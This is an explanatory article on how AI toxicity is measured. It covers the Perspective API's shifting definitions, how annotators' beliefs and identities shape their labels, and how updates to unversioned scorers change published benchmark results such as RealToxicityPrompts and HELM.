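# Measurement problems in AI toxicity research: definitions, disagreeing annotators and black-box scorers

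## What does a toxicity score measure, and do researchers agree on what "toxic" means?

In research on online abuse and on language models, "toxicity" is a broad term for rude, abusive or hateful language, with no agreed definition. Researchers usually measure it with a program that gives each text a score. They use these scores to argue, for example, that politicians have grown more hostile on social media or that one chatbot is safer than another.

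For most of the past decade, toxicity scores came largely from the Perspective API, a free scoring service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017. (An API lets one program send requests to another.) In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) put its peak traffic at 500 million requests a day and reviewed 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers tested Perspective itself in 83 of those papers, used it to study online discourse in another 50, to filter training text for language models in 29, and to evaluate the models in 61. As of December 2026, Jigsaw plans to close the service on 31 December, though researchers have kept publishing results based on it. For example, Singh, Mondal and Menczer (May 2026) used it to score posts on X from the 2024 US presidential election.

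In measurement theory, a construct is the explicitly defined thing a researcher sets out to measure. An operationalisation is the procedure that turns the construct into a label or a number, such as a rating question or a piece of software. Construct validity is the degree to which theory and evidence support the claim that the label or number measures the construct.

### From a comment to a number

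Jigsaw's slides on the website of the conference organiser Data Council use the comment "Shut up. You're an idiot!" as an example. Before any software can score it, somebody has to decide what counts as toxic. The scoring service Perspective API, on its page *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably make somebody leave the conversation. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the part about leaving to a meeting between Jigsaw's Conversation AI team and women whom harassers had targeted in the Gamergate campaign. The team concluded that abuse makes people stop expressing themselves, and set out to help websites keep them talking.

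Annotators, the people who label or rate texts for a dataset, then read the comment and answer a rating question based on the definition. In Jigsaw's slides, the question repeats the definition almost word for word, except that it asks whether the comment would make "you" leave.

Suppose ten annotators read the comment and eight say it is toxic. Combining their answers into a single label is called aggregation. A majority vote gives "toxic", while an average gives 0.8. Sketch Engine's *Toxicity Corpus*, a searchable collection of public comments from the defunct Civil Comments platform, uses the second method and labels each comment with the fraction of annotators who considered it toxic. That fraction measures how many people agreed, not how bad the comment was, and it depends partly on who the annotators are and what they believe.

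A classifier is a program that learns from these labelled examples to predict the labels of new texts. Perspective's classifier learned from millions of comments, including some from Wikipedia and The New York Times. Users can send it text but cannot inspect the model, its training data or its updates, so it is a black-box scorer. It receives only the text, without information about the speaker, the target or the rest of the conversation.

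The output is a score between 0 and 1. In the slides, "Shut up. You're an idiot!" gets 0.9 for toxicity. Its scores for six other attributes are 0.4 each for insult and profanity, 0.2 for identity attack, and 0.1 each for severe toxicity, threat and sexually explicit language. The insult score is oddly low, since the text is purely an insult. Jigsaw defines each attribute in only one sentence and, as Hartmann and colleagues complain, does not explain how the attributes relate to overall toxicity or whether the list is complete.

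Finally, a researcher or moderator sets a threshold, the score above which a text counts as toxic. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) reports that the threshold is usually between 0.5 and 0.7. By that standard, the example comment is toxic but not an insult.

Under Jigsaw's published definition, a toxic comment must be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and must also be likely to make people leave a discussion. The annotation scheme that Hartmann and colleagues examined requires only one of these conditions. Conversation AI's project page is also looser, describing the score as similarity to comments that people called "toxic" or that would make them leave. Jigsaw's slides, however, give the strict wording as the annotation question. A rude joke that everyone in the thread enjoys counts as toxic under the looser rule but not the strict one, and so does a polite comment so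 tedious that readers leave. Because Jigsaw left much of its annotation process undocumented, outsiders cannot tell which rule produced which labels.

Hartmann and colleagues also doubt that toxic comments reliably drive people away, and cite several studies of engagement. In a 2025 field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there and the number of advertisements they saw. In observational work from 2021, hostility towards the opposing group was the strongest predictor of shares and retweets on Facebook and Twitter, and toxic conversations on Twitter had larger and deeper reply trees. Motte, in a job-market paper on insults in US politics, lists the field experiment among studies that use Perspective's score. If it did use that score, the content keeping people on the site was content that Perspective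 had rated as likely to make people leave.

Toxic comments could still drive some people away even when total engagement rises, because an insult can push its target out of a thread while drawing in spectators. The effect would then depend on the reader, and a classifier that receives only the text has no information about the reader.

### What a score of 0.7 means

A toxicity score is closer to an estimate of how likely readers are to call a text toxic at all than a measure of how toxic it is. In Jigsaw's own example, the same comment gets 0.9 for toxicity and 0.1 for severe toxicity, so a score of 0.9 does not mean "very toxic". A mild insult in plain words can therefore score higher than a veiled threat.

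A score of 0.7 also doesn't mean that 70% of the texts with that score in a given collection are toxic. According to Jigsaw's technical documentation, which Hartmann and colleagues cite, the company normalises its scores against a dataset that is half toxic and half non-toxic. Few real collections are so evenly split. If we generously assume that the scores are perfectly calibrated for the even mix, exactly 70% of the texts scoring 0.7 there are toxic. We can then work out the share for a forum where 5% of texts are toxic. The calculation is easiest in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not.

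- In the even mix, the odds at a score of 0.7 are 0.7 / 0.3 = 7/3. Toxic and non-toxic texts are equally common there, so this score must turn up 7/3 times as often among toxic texts as among the rest.
- On the forum, before anyone looks at a score, the odds that a text is toxic are 0.05 / 0.95 = 1/19.
- The score multiplies those odds: 1/19 × 7/3 = 7/57.
- As a probability, that is 7 / (7 + 57) = 7/64, or about 11%.

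So about eight in nine of the forum's texts with that score would be harmless. Only texts scoring above 0.95 would be more likely toxic than not. This calculation assumes that only the mix of toxic and harmless texts has changed, and that the forum's toxic texts resemble those in Jigsaw's dataset, which they may not. A threshold of 0.7 can therefore mean different things in different studies, and averaging the scores of a million posts does not estimate what share of them is toxic.

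### Six datasets and five definitions

Perspective's definition is one of many. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared six public datasets of English text: four from Twitter, one from Facebook, and one of nearly 160,000 Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw released for a public competition. The instructions to annotators differed in kind as well as in wording. One dataset's guidelines list eleven signs of hate speech, including support for particular hashtags. Another dataset's guidelines in effect define covert aggression as any aggression that is not overt. Fortuna and colleagues found no definitions of the categories in Jigsaw's dataset and assumed that Perspective's applied.

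Fortuna and colleagues then tested whether categories with similar names contained similar texts. They turned each message into a vector, a list of numbers that places words with related meanings near each other, and averaged the vectors in each category to find its centre. "Toxicity" in Jigsaw's dataset and "aggression" in the Facebook one were not close together, although both are general terms for abusive behaviour. "Sexism" in one Twitter dataset was closer to Jigsaw's "toxicity" than to "misogyny" in another. The method is crude because averaged word vectors also reflect topic and platform, and they acknowledge that this may partly explain why Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments differ from the other datasets.

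Their second experiment ran Perspective's toxicity classifier on each category, mixed with harmless messages from the same dataset. They measured its performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (what share of the flagged texts belong to the category) with recall (what share of the category's texts get flagged). Perspective scored highest on the "toxicity" and "offensive" categories, lower on hate speech, and lowest on aggression, racism, severe toxicity and threats. Part of the difference arises because F1 tends to fall when a category is rare, as threats are. But the score for hate speech also varied from one dataset to the next, so datasets that use the same label may not be labeling the same thing.

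The labels in Jigsaw's dataset do not always follow its own scheme. The scheme treats obscenity, insults, threats and identity hate as subtypes of toxicity, so any message with one of those labels should also be labeled toxic. Fortuna and colleagues counted 317 messages labeled "obscene" but not "toxic", and found the same mismatch for 301 insults, 54 cases of identity hate and 22 threats. These are small numbers in a dataset of that size. The mismatches may come from aggregating each label separately, or from annotators who reasonably thought that swearing need not be hostile.

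In *Harmful Language Datasets*, a study that involved Jigsaw staff, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of definitions more directly by changing them. They drew 1,000 texts from three of those datasets and had crowdworkers relabel them under five definitions. The instructions kept the same examples and changed only the term and its definition. The researchers measured inter-annotator agreement, or how far annotators give the same labels, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was low overall and varied between repetitions. It was steadiest for "toxic" and for a catch-all definition covering anything hateful, offensive, toxic or abusive, but stayed below 0.5 even for those two. Tweets from a hate-speech dataset were labelled more consistently for toxicity than for hate speech. Each repetition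 used new texts and not necessarily the same people, so the instability cannot all be attributed to the definitions.

Korre and colleagues also trained a classifier on the hate-speech labels of one Twitter dataset and tested it on texts from Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments. Against the original labels its accuracy, the share of texts it got right, was 0.75. Against the new labels, the result depended on the definition:

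| Term | Definition given to annotators, in short | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make you leave | 0.83 |
| Any of the four | Hateful, offensive, toxic or abusive | 0.82 |
| Offensive | Unacceptable language or a targeted offence, veiled or direct | 0.62 |
| Abusive | Hurtful language, including hate speech and profanity | 0.59 |
| Hate speech | Hatred towards a group, or intent to demean its members | 0.59 |

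A classifier trained on hate-speech labels thus did best when annotators were looking for toxicity and tied for worst when they were looking for hate speech. Korre and colleagues suggest that broad definitions are easier for both people and models. That does not quite fit their own table, where "abusive" is about as broad as "toxic" but tied for the lowest score. Each figure also rests on at most 250 texts. Still, a reader who saw only the 0.83 would judge the same software very differently from one who saw only the 0.59.

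Fortuna and colleagues tested a version of Perspective that Jigsaw has since replaced, and Korre and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, so neither study's figures describe what current systems can do. The problems with definitions remain, however. Bortone and Pasta (2026), in *From Hate Speech to Toxicity*, describe how computational research and platform policy increasingly use "toxicity" as a category for harmful communication. This changes the concept as well as the word, because hate speech has a target group and toxicity need not have one. Newer moderation models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let users write the definition into the instructions. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this leaves the definition to whoever writes the instructions, and that people track versions of those instructions no more carefully than they tracked versions of models.

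### Borrowing the score

Practical problems arise when researchers use a toxicity score to measure something else, such as incivility, which political scientists often want to measure. *The Distorting Prism of Social Media* (Kim, Guess and colleagues, 2021) defines toxic comments as those that express disrespect through insults, profanity, name-calling, personal attacks or bigoted terms. It then measures them with Perspective, whose definition depends on whether a comment is likely to make people leave a discussion. The two definitions overlap a good deal, but how much they overlap has to be tested empirically.

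Hartmann and colleagues report that Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025) compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of Congress with human coding of political incivility. They tried every possible threshold, and the best F1 was 0.33. If precision and recall were equal at that threshold, about two in three flagged tweets would not be uncivil, and Perspective would miss about two in three uncivil tweets.

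That result bears on a well-known study of the same politicians, *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (2022), in which Frimer, Aujla and colleagues ran what they call a validated classifier over 1.3 million congressional tweets and found that incivility rose by 23% over a decade. Hartmann and colleagues count this among the studies that use Perspective's toxicity score to measure a different construct without acknowledging the difference. A poor F1 on single tweets does not refute the trend, because errors that stay constant over the years partly cancel out, but it leaves open whether incivility is what rose. In a 2024 talk that the blog snurb.info summarised, the researcher Patrícia Rossini warned that off-the-shelf tools tend to emphasise "bad language" over more complex forms of toxicity. If that holds for Congress, the 23% could be largely a rise in coarse words,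 which is a narrower finding than a rise in incivility.

Scores can become even less reliable when the text is in another language. Nogara and colleagues took German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, machine-translated them into English and scored both versions. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. Machine translation can lose swear words, so they repeated the test with Italian tweets translated into both German and English, and got similar results. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English summaries of the same articles. At a threshold of 0.7, a moderator would remove ten times more tweets in German than in English translation. The version of the study published in 2025 puts the average at four times more. The researchers found that neither umlauts nor particular words were responsible, but they could not investigate further because they could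 not inspect the model.

Some earlier comparisons between countries now look doubtful. Nogara and colleagues mention a study of Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory, which found the German messages more toxic than the English ones. The German messages may have been more toxic, but the scorer would have tended to produce that result anyway. Scores for non-English text can also be too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

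### Should everyone use the same definition?

Much of this disagreement may be reasonable, because people measure toxicity for different purposes. A newspaper that wants to keep readers in its comment section has good reason to care whether comments drive people away. A political scientist may care about contempt between opponents even when nobody leaves, and a hate-speech researcher needs to know whom a comment attacks. If they all used one definition, their numbers would look comparable, but most of them would be measuring the wrong thing.

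This is a sound defence of variety. Motte, for example, used Perspective's score but also had a language model code each congressional tweet according to a written definition of toxicity in politics, which explicitly excludes respectful criticism. Readers can disagree with that definition because they can see it. Hartmann and colleagues likewise consider it a lesser problem when researchers use Perspective's identity-attack score as a stand-in for hate speech, since those researchers typically admit that the two differ.

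Differing purposes do not excuse a study that never states its construct, or one that takes a score built for comment moderation and calls the result incivility or model safety. They do not justify comparing such studies either. If one team counts insults and another counts comments that drive people away, the difference between their percentages does not measure a difference in toxicity. Differing purposes also cannot explain why Jigsaw, which had a single purpose, published one rule and had annotators apply another. Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Use of the Words Health and Toxicity in Content Moderation* covers researchers who think the vagueness is useful, because when platforms treat an ambiguous label as a scientific quantity, a complicated social problem starts to look like one that machine learning can solve.

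Stating the definition takes little effort, and Fortuna and colleagues recommended in 2020 that anyone who builds a dataset do so clearly and show how new categories relate to existing ones. But a definition will not make annotators agree. The crowdworkers in the study by Korre and colleagues had an explicit definition with examples and still often labeled the same text differently.

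## Why do people disagree about which texts are toxic?

Annotators may label the same text differently because some are careless, the instructions are vague, or they hold different views about what is offensive. The cause matters to anyone who uses a toxicity score, because averaging enough labels cancels out random error, but if annotators hold different views, the average depends on whom the researchers recruited.

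### Beliefs and ratings in two US studies

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested how well people's beliefs predict their ratings. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In one study, 641 people each rated the same 15 posts, so the researchers could compare many people on identical texts. In the other, which is closer to how researchers usually build a dataset, 173 people rated 571 posts. Each of those posts had six raters: two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants.

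The posts were of three types:

- Anti-Black posts express racial prejudice, often without a single rude word. One begins "Where is white history month?"
- AAE posts are in African American English, a set of varieties of US English common among, but not limited to, Black speakers.
- Vulgar posts contain swear words that do not refer to anybody's identity, such as a complaint about mosquito bites.

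In the 15-post study, each post belonged to only one type, so that a reaction to swearing could not be mistaken for a reaction to dialect.

Sap and colleagues asked participants to rate how "toxic/hateful/disrespectful or offensive" each post seemed to them, and how much it could seem so to anyone, then averaged the two answers into an offensiveness score. They asked separately how racist the post was, since people can find a swear word offensive without thinking it racist. The offensiveness questions still combine several terms, so readers can't tell from a rating which of them the rater had in mind.

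After rating the texts, the annotators answered questions about seven attitudes: racist beliefs, belief that hate speech does harm, support for the freedom to say offensive things, traditionalism, attachment to "correct" English, empathy and altruism. On the racist-beliefs scale, for example, they indicated how far they agreed that discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States.

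The main results of the 15-post study are correlations (r), which run from -1 to 1. Squaring r gives the share of the variance (how much ratings differ between people) that the attitude statistically accounts for.

| Posts | Attitude | Rating | r | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black | Racist beliefs | Racism | -0.574 | 33% |
| Anti-Black | Belief that hate speech does harm | Racism | 0.528 | 28% |
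| Anti-Black | Conservative politics | Racism | -0.441 | 19% |
| Vulgar | Traditionalism | Offensiveness | 0.252 | 6% |
| Vulgar | Conservative politics | Offensiveness | 0.171 | 3% |
| AAE | Racist beliefs | Racism | 0.089 | 0.8% |

These shares can't be added together, because the attitudes are strongly correlated. For instance, people who scored high on racist beliefs tended to score low on belief in the harm of hate speech (r = -0.711).

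Conservatives rated anti-Black posts as less toxic than liberals did, but vulgar posts as more toxic. A dataset with more conservative annotators would therefore differ in which texts are labeled toxic, not only in how many.

The anti-Black result is large, but part of it is almost guaranteed because the scale and the rating question partly measure the same opinion. Somebody who agrees with the scale's statement that minorities are "getting too demanding in their push for equal rights" will probably see little wrong with a post asking for a white history month. The result still matters in practice because most people who build datasets never ask about that opinion.

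The evidence on AAE is much weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, people with stronger racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic. In the 15-post study, that claim depends on a correlation that accounts for less than 1% of the variance in racism ratings, and no attitude predicted how offensive people found the AAE posts.

The 571-post study also found that conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive (coefficient 0.143) and more racist (0.206), traditionalists rated them as more offensive (0.137), and supporters of free offensive speech rated them as more racist (0.217). These coefficients come from a regression model that allows for each annotator's general strictness, so squaring them does not give a share of variance. Annotators' racist beliefs had only a borderline link with offensiveness ratings (0.133) and no significant link with racism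 ratings.

However, the AAE posts in this larger set could also contain swear words and slurs. For posts with a reclaimed slur, one that members of the targeted group use among themselves, the coefficient for conservatism and racism ratings rose to 0.465. Some raters may have been reacting more to particular words than to the dialect.

Sap and colleagues expected white annotators to rate AAE posts as more toxic than Black annotators did, but found no significant difference in either study. One explanation they offer is that Black Americans themselves differ in how they perceive AAE. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) likewise describes varied attitudes to reclaimed language within the same communities. The lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that the two groups agree. Only about 83 of the 641 participants in the 15-post study were Black, and the measured gap in offensiveness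 ratings was 0.14 standard deviations, plus or minus about 0.23. That range includes 0.30, the gap the same study found between Black and white participants for anti-Black posts.

### Whose views do Perspective's scores match?

If beliefs affect labels, a classifier trained on them could pick up some people's beliefs more than others'. Sap and colleagues looked for this in a small case study. In October 2021 they ran the 571 posts through Perspective. They split the annotators at the average on each attitude scale and calculated how closely each group's ratings followed Perspective's scores.

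Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people low in them (0.17). The p-value for the difference was 0.056, so a gap at least this large would appear about 6% of the time if the groups did not differ. Sap and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Perspective, like people with racist beliefs, underestimates the toxicity of anti-Black posts.

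The correlations can't show that Perspective underestimates toxicity as one group does, because a correlation shows whether two sets of numbers put the posts in a similar order, not whether they are at a similar level. Suppose Perspective scores three posts 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and a rater gives them 3, 4 and 5 out of 5 for racism. The correlation is perfect, although Perspective's scores would class all three posts as harmless and the rater objects to all of them. Researchers would have to compare levels, for example by counting how many posts fall above a threshold.

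The gap between 0.29 and 0.17 could also come from the spread of the ratings. People low in racist beliefs probably rated most anti-Black posts as highly racist. If nearly all their ratings were 4s and 5s, the ratings would vary little, and the correlation would be low even if Perspective matched their views as well as it matched everyone else's. Both correlations are also weak, since Perspective's scores account for only about 8% and 3% of the variance in the ratings.

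The case study made 80 comparisons of this kind, across ten traits, four types of text and two ratings. Thirteen had p-values below 0.05, compared with about four expected by chance alone. Perspective's scores probably follow some groups' ratings more closely than others', but any single comparison is weak evidence. The clearest gap was for AAE posts, where the scores followed women's racism ratings more closely than men's (a difference of 0.22, p < 0.001). Sap and colleagues describe the analysis as a pilot.

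### Dialect, identity and politics in other studies

An earlier experiment, reported in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), gives stronger evidence on dialect. The paper notes that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and gave an equivalent in African American English (AAE), "I saw his ass yesterday", 95%. The experiment tested whether annotators would judge AAE more mildly if they recognised it as AAE. Separate groups of workers labelled 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third was encouraged to think about the author's likely race.

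With "no" counted as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1, the average answer to whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 with either kind of information. The average for whether it offended the workers themselves fell from 0.33 to 0.25 when they thought about race, but did not fall significantly when they saw only the dialect. So part of the problem with AAE was that annotators lacked information about the speaker, which Perspective lacks too. The 2019 paper acknowledges that some workers may also have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, without changing their opinions.

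Another approach is to recruit annotators by identity. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, a study from Google and Jigsaw, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) had three groups of Americans rate the same 25,500 news comments: African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and a control group of people who were neither. Each comment received five ratings from each group. The control group's odds of calling a comment toxic were 4.3% lower than the LGBTQ group's and 1.4% lower than the African American group's, though the second difference was not significant. The gaps were larger for threats, where the control group's odds were 28.6% lower than the African American group's. For insults, the control group's odds were 6.6% higher.

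These averages are close partly because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. On 12.4% of comments, the African American and control groups' average toxicity ratings differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of those comments, 71% mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of the comments on which the averages were equal. With only five raters per group, some gaps that large would arise by chance between any two sets of people, and comments about identity may be more contentious for everybody. Goyal and colleagues also used only raters who had passed a screening test on toxicity, which probably made the groups more alike.

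People outside a targeted group sometimes rate content about that group as more toxic than its members do. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared annotators who belonged to the group that a text was about with annotators who did not. Outsiders gave lower toxicity ratings than group members to content targeting Asian people, but higher ratings to content targeting Black people, LGBTQ people and women.

The effect of politics also depends on the subject. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023), 109 US workers looked for misogynistic hate speech in tweets sent to seven public figures. When asked for a yes or no answer, right-leaning workers tagged 41.5% of the tweets as hate speech and left-leaning workers tagged 28.9%. By contrast, conservatives in the 15-post study had given anti-Black posts lower ratings. Workers who scored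 high on benevolent sexism, the belief that women are delicate and need men's protection, also tagged more tweets (r = 0.477). In *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024), annotators with authoritarian views labelled more items as sexist, while those who favoured social hierarchies or held neosexist views labelled fewer, even though people often group these attitudes together.

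*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) partly supports the idea that beliefs matter more than demographics. It reanalysed four datasets with a model that gives each annotator and each text its own baseline, so that a few unusually strict people do not look like a group effect. In two of the datasets, no single annotator trait predicted ratings, but combinations sometimes did. In one, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, and older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. In a third dataset, the most consistent predictors were whether the annotator was fine with seeing a comment and whether they wanted it removed, but these questions are so close to asking whether the comment is toxic that they explain little.

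The fourth dataset is the main evidence from outside the United States. For *D3CODE* (2024), 4,309 people in 21 countries rated English comments from Jigsaw's datasets and answered a questionnaire about their moral values. Maurer and colleagues split these annotators randomly into two equal groups and analysed each separately. In both groups, ratings varied with how much people cared about protecting others from harm. But only about half of the effects they found appeared in both groups, so even two samples with the same mix of people can give different answers. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) also explains that the comments were chosen to provoke disagreement and moral judgement, so they are not typical.

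Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, reanalyzed data from *Annotators with Attitudes* to find comments that split raters into opposing camps. Gender was significantly related to these splits, although the original analysis of the 571 posts had found no gender difference in average ratings. Ethnicity was not significantly related to the splits in this data, but it was in the three other datasets they examined. In datasets with only five or six raters per comment, some splits did not fit any grouping of the raters. They estimate that up to 20 raters per comment would be enough to link such splits to groups reliably.

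### Is disagreement just careless work?

Carelessness cannot explain the strongest result in *Annotators with Attitudes*, a strong negative correlation between annotators' racist beliefs and how racist they rated anti-Black posts. People who click at random produce ratings unrelated to their beliefs, which pulls correlations towards zero. People who pick high numbers throughout would score high on racist beliefs and rate every post as highly racist, which would produce a positive correlation. A few such people could produce something like the tiny positive correlation for posts in African American English, though, even with the study's three attention checks.

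In the misogyny study, carelessness is harder to rule out. In the yes-or-no task, left-leaning workers agreed with the experts on 70.3% of tweets, right-leaning workers on 62.6% and centrists on 57.5%. A worker who clicked at random would have agreed with the experts about half the time, and one who tagged nothing would have agreed 64% of the time, because the experts had judged 90 of the 140 tweets not to be hate speech. Some of the apparent effect of politics could therefore come from differences in effort, although Hettiachchi and colleagues did exclude nine workers who failed attention checks.

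Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, tried to count the causes of disagreement. A linguist examined 2,574 tweets on which five crowdworkers had disagreed about offensiveness, and assigned each disagreement a most likely cause. The linguist attributed 1,699 to the annotators' subjectivity, 503 to ambiguous language, 360 to missing information and only 12 to sloppy work. Sloppy work was rare partly because the dataset's creators had already removed unreliable workers. The linguist had to guess the causes from the text, knowing nothing about the annotators, and could attribute a disagreement to personal bias because the tweet was about a divisive topic. The count suggests that careful workers still disagree a lot, but it doesn't establish why.

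Error and difference of opinion can also occur in the same dataset, and common methods for finding bad workers may confuse them. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 annotators, about a fifth of whom belonged to a minority with different opinions on some items. They set how careless each annotator was, so they could check estimates of reliability against the true values. The estimates from a method that treats any departure from the consensus as a mistake had a correlation of 0.58 with the true values. Allowing each group its own correct answer raised this to 0.81. A researcher who uses the consensus method on real data could therefore dismiss competent annotators for holding a minority view.

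### Vague instructions

Vague instructions explain disagreement about toxicity better than carelessness does. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive annotation, in which people give their own views, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply a written rule. To compare the two methods, the researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 tweets. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

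| What annotators received | Kappa |
|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, so in that sense the objection is right. But annotators given a short definition disagreed no less than those asked for their personal opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues conclude that annotators with little guidance tend to apply their own views. If so, vague instructions let existing differences of opinion affect the labels.

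Whether a disagreement is an error depends on what the researcher asked for. If annotators were given a detailed rule, a disagreement means that someone misapplied it or that it has a gap. If they were asked how offensive a post seems "to you", as in *Annotators with Attitudes*, two people can give opposite answers and both report their opinions correctly. A company building a hate-speech filter can still reasonably decide that people who see nothing wrong with anti-Black posts should not determine what it removes. Others can read and challenge that decision if the company writes it into its guidelines, whereas a majority vote leaves the decision to whoever signed up for the task.

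High agreement among annotators does not show that their guidelines are good. If the guidelines treat every use of a reclaimed slur as hateful, annotators can agree perfectly while labelling friendly greetings that use the slur as hate speech.

Jigsaw's annotation question falls between the two approaches. It gives a one-sentence definition, much like the short one that Röttger and colleagues tested, and then asks whether the comment would make "you" leave the discussion. Some annotators will treat this as a rule to apply and others as a request for their opinion. Hettiachchi and colleagues found both attitudes in interviews with nine crowdworkers. One followed the requester's rules on hate speech even when the rules seemed wrong, partly because workers who deviate may not get paid. Another assumed that requesters were partly paying for personal experience. Averaging labels from two such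 people mixes one person's application of a rule with the other's personal opinion.

Outsiders can rarely tell whose opinions went into a dataset. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that more than half (78) report no annotator demographics. Age and gender are the most commonly reported traits, at 33 datasets each. Only three datasets report political leanings, even though in the 15-post study these predicted ratings of anti-Black posts far better than gender did.

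## What happens to published results when the scoring tool changes or closes?

The same text can get a different toxicity score after an update to the scoring tool. Jigsaw has retrained Perspective over the years without numbering the versions, and it warned users that scores might change unannounced. This matters little to a moderator who only needs today's score. But researchers often compare new scores with ones published years earlier, and they can mistake the effect of an unannounced update for a change in the texts.

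The best evidence comes from tests of language models, because many of them follow the same protocol.

### How the standard test works

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) set out to measure how often language models continue web text with something toxic. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, choosing 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale because toxic sentences are rare online. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt.

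A language model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and Perspective scores them. Researchers report the results separately for toxic prompts, meaning those that Perspective scores above 0.5, and for the rest. They use three main metrics:

- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over all prompts. It describes the model's worst behaviour.
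- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores above the threshold, usually 0.5.
- Toxic fraction, which a later benchmark called HELM introduced, is the share of all continuations that score above the threshold.

GPT-3, the largest model in the 2020 study, produced at least one toxic continuation for half of the non-toxic prompts. That figure depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each continuation has an independent 5% chance of being toxic, the chance of getting at least one is 72% with 25 attempts (1 − 0.95²⁵), 40% with ten and 23% with five. HELM uses five attempts, and *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual benchmark, uses ten.

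The multilingual benchmark also allows continuations of up to 512 tokens, or roughly 2,000 characters of English. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, and Jigsaw's documentation did not mention this. If so, most of the text in the longest continuations went unscored.

Gehman and two co-authors compared Perspective with their own judgements on two small samples. They agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents but only 80% of 100 texts by GPT-2, so the scorer was somewhat less reliable on the kind of text it scores in the benchmark.

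To see what an update can do, suppose a model writes five continuations of one prompt, and two versions of a scorer rate them:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55 | 0.08, 0.15, 0.25, 0.33, 0.45 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Maximum | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Any above 0.5? | Yes | No |
| Toxic fraction | 20% | 0% |

The new version of the scorer is only slightly more lenient, but one score has dropped below the threshold, so the toxic fraction falls from 20% to zero. Anyone who saw only the two fractions would think the model had improved.

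### Rescoring published results

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) tested whether changes to the scoring tool had affected published results by sending the RealToxicityPrompts texts to Perspective again in February 2023. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They call this a 49% reduction, including in the published EMNLP version, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat that figure, but the correct figure from these counts is 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. Scores for threats and severe toxicity shifted even more than the general toxicity score.

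Part of this fall would probably have happened even if the new version were no more lenient in general. Gehman and colleagues had picked a quarter of their sentences because the old version scored them above 0.75, so their sample included sentences that version had wrongly scored as toxic. A version that makes different mistakes will score many of those sentences lower. The 46% is therefore a poor guide to how far scores fell for ordinary text.

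The HELM results don't have this problem, because nobody chose the outputs by their scores. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a Stanford benchmark that adds new models over time, and by early 2023 it covered 37. It scored each model's outputs once and kept the result. In April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs with the version of Perspective then in use.

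For toxic prompts, the toxic fractions of 13 models changed, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd, with first being the least toxic. One Microsoft model fell two places even though its own toxic fraction stayed at 9.6%.

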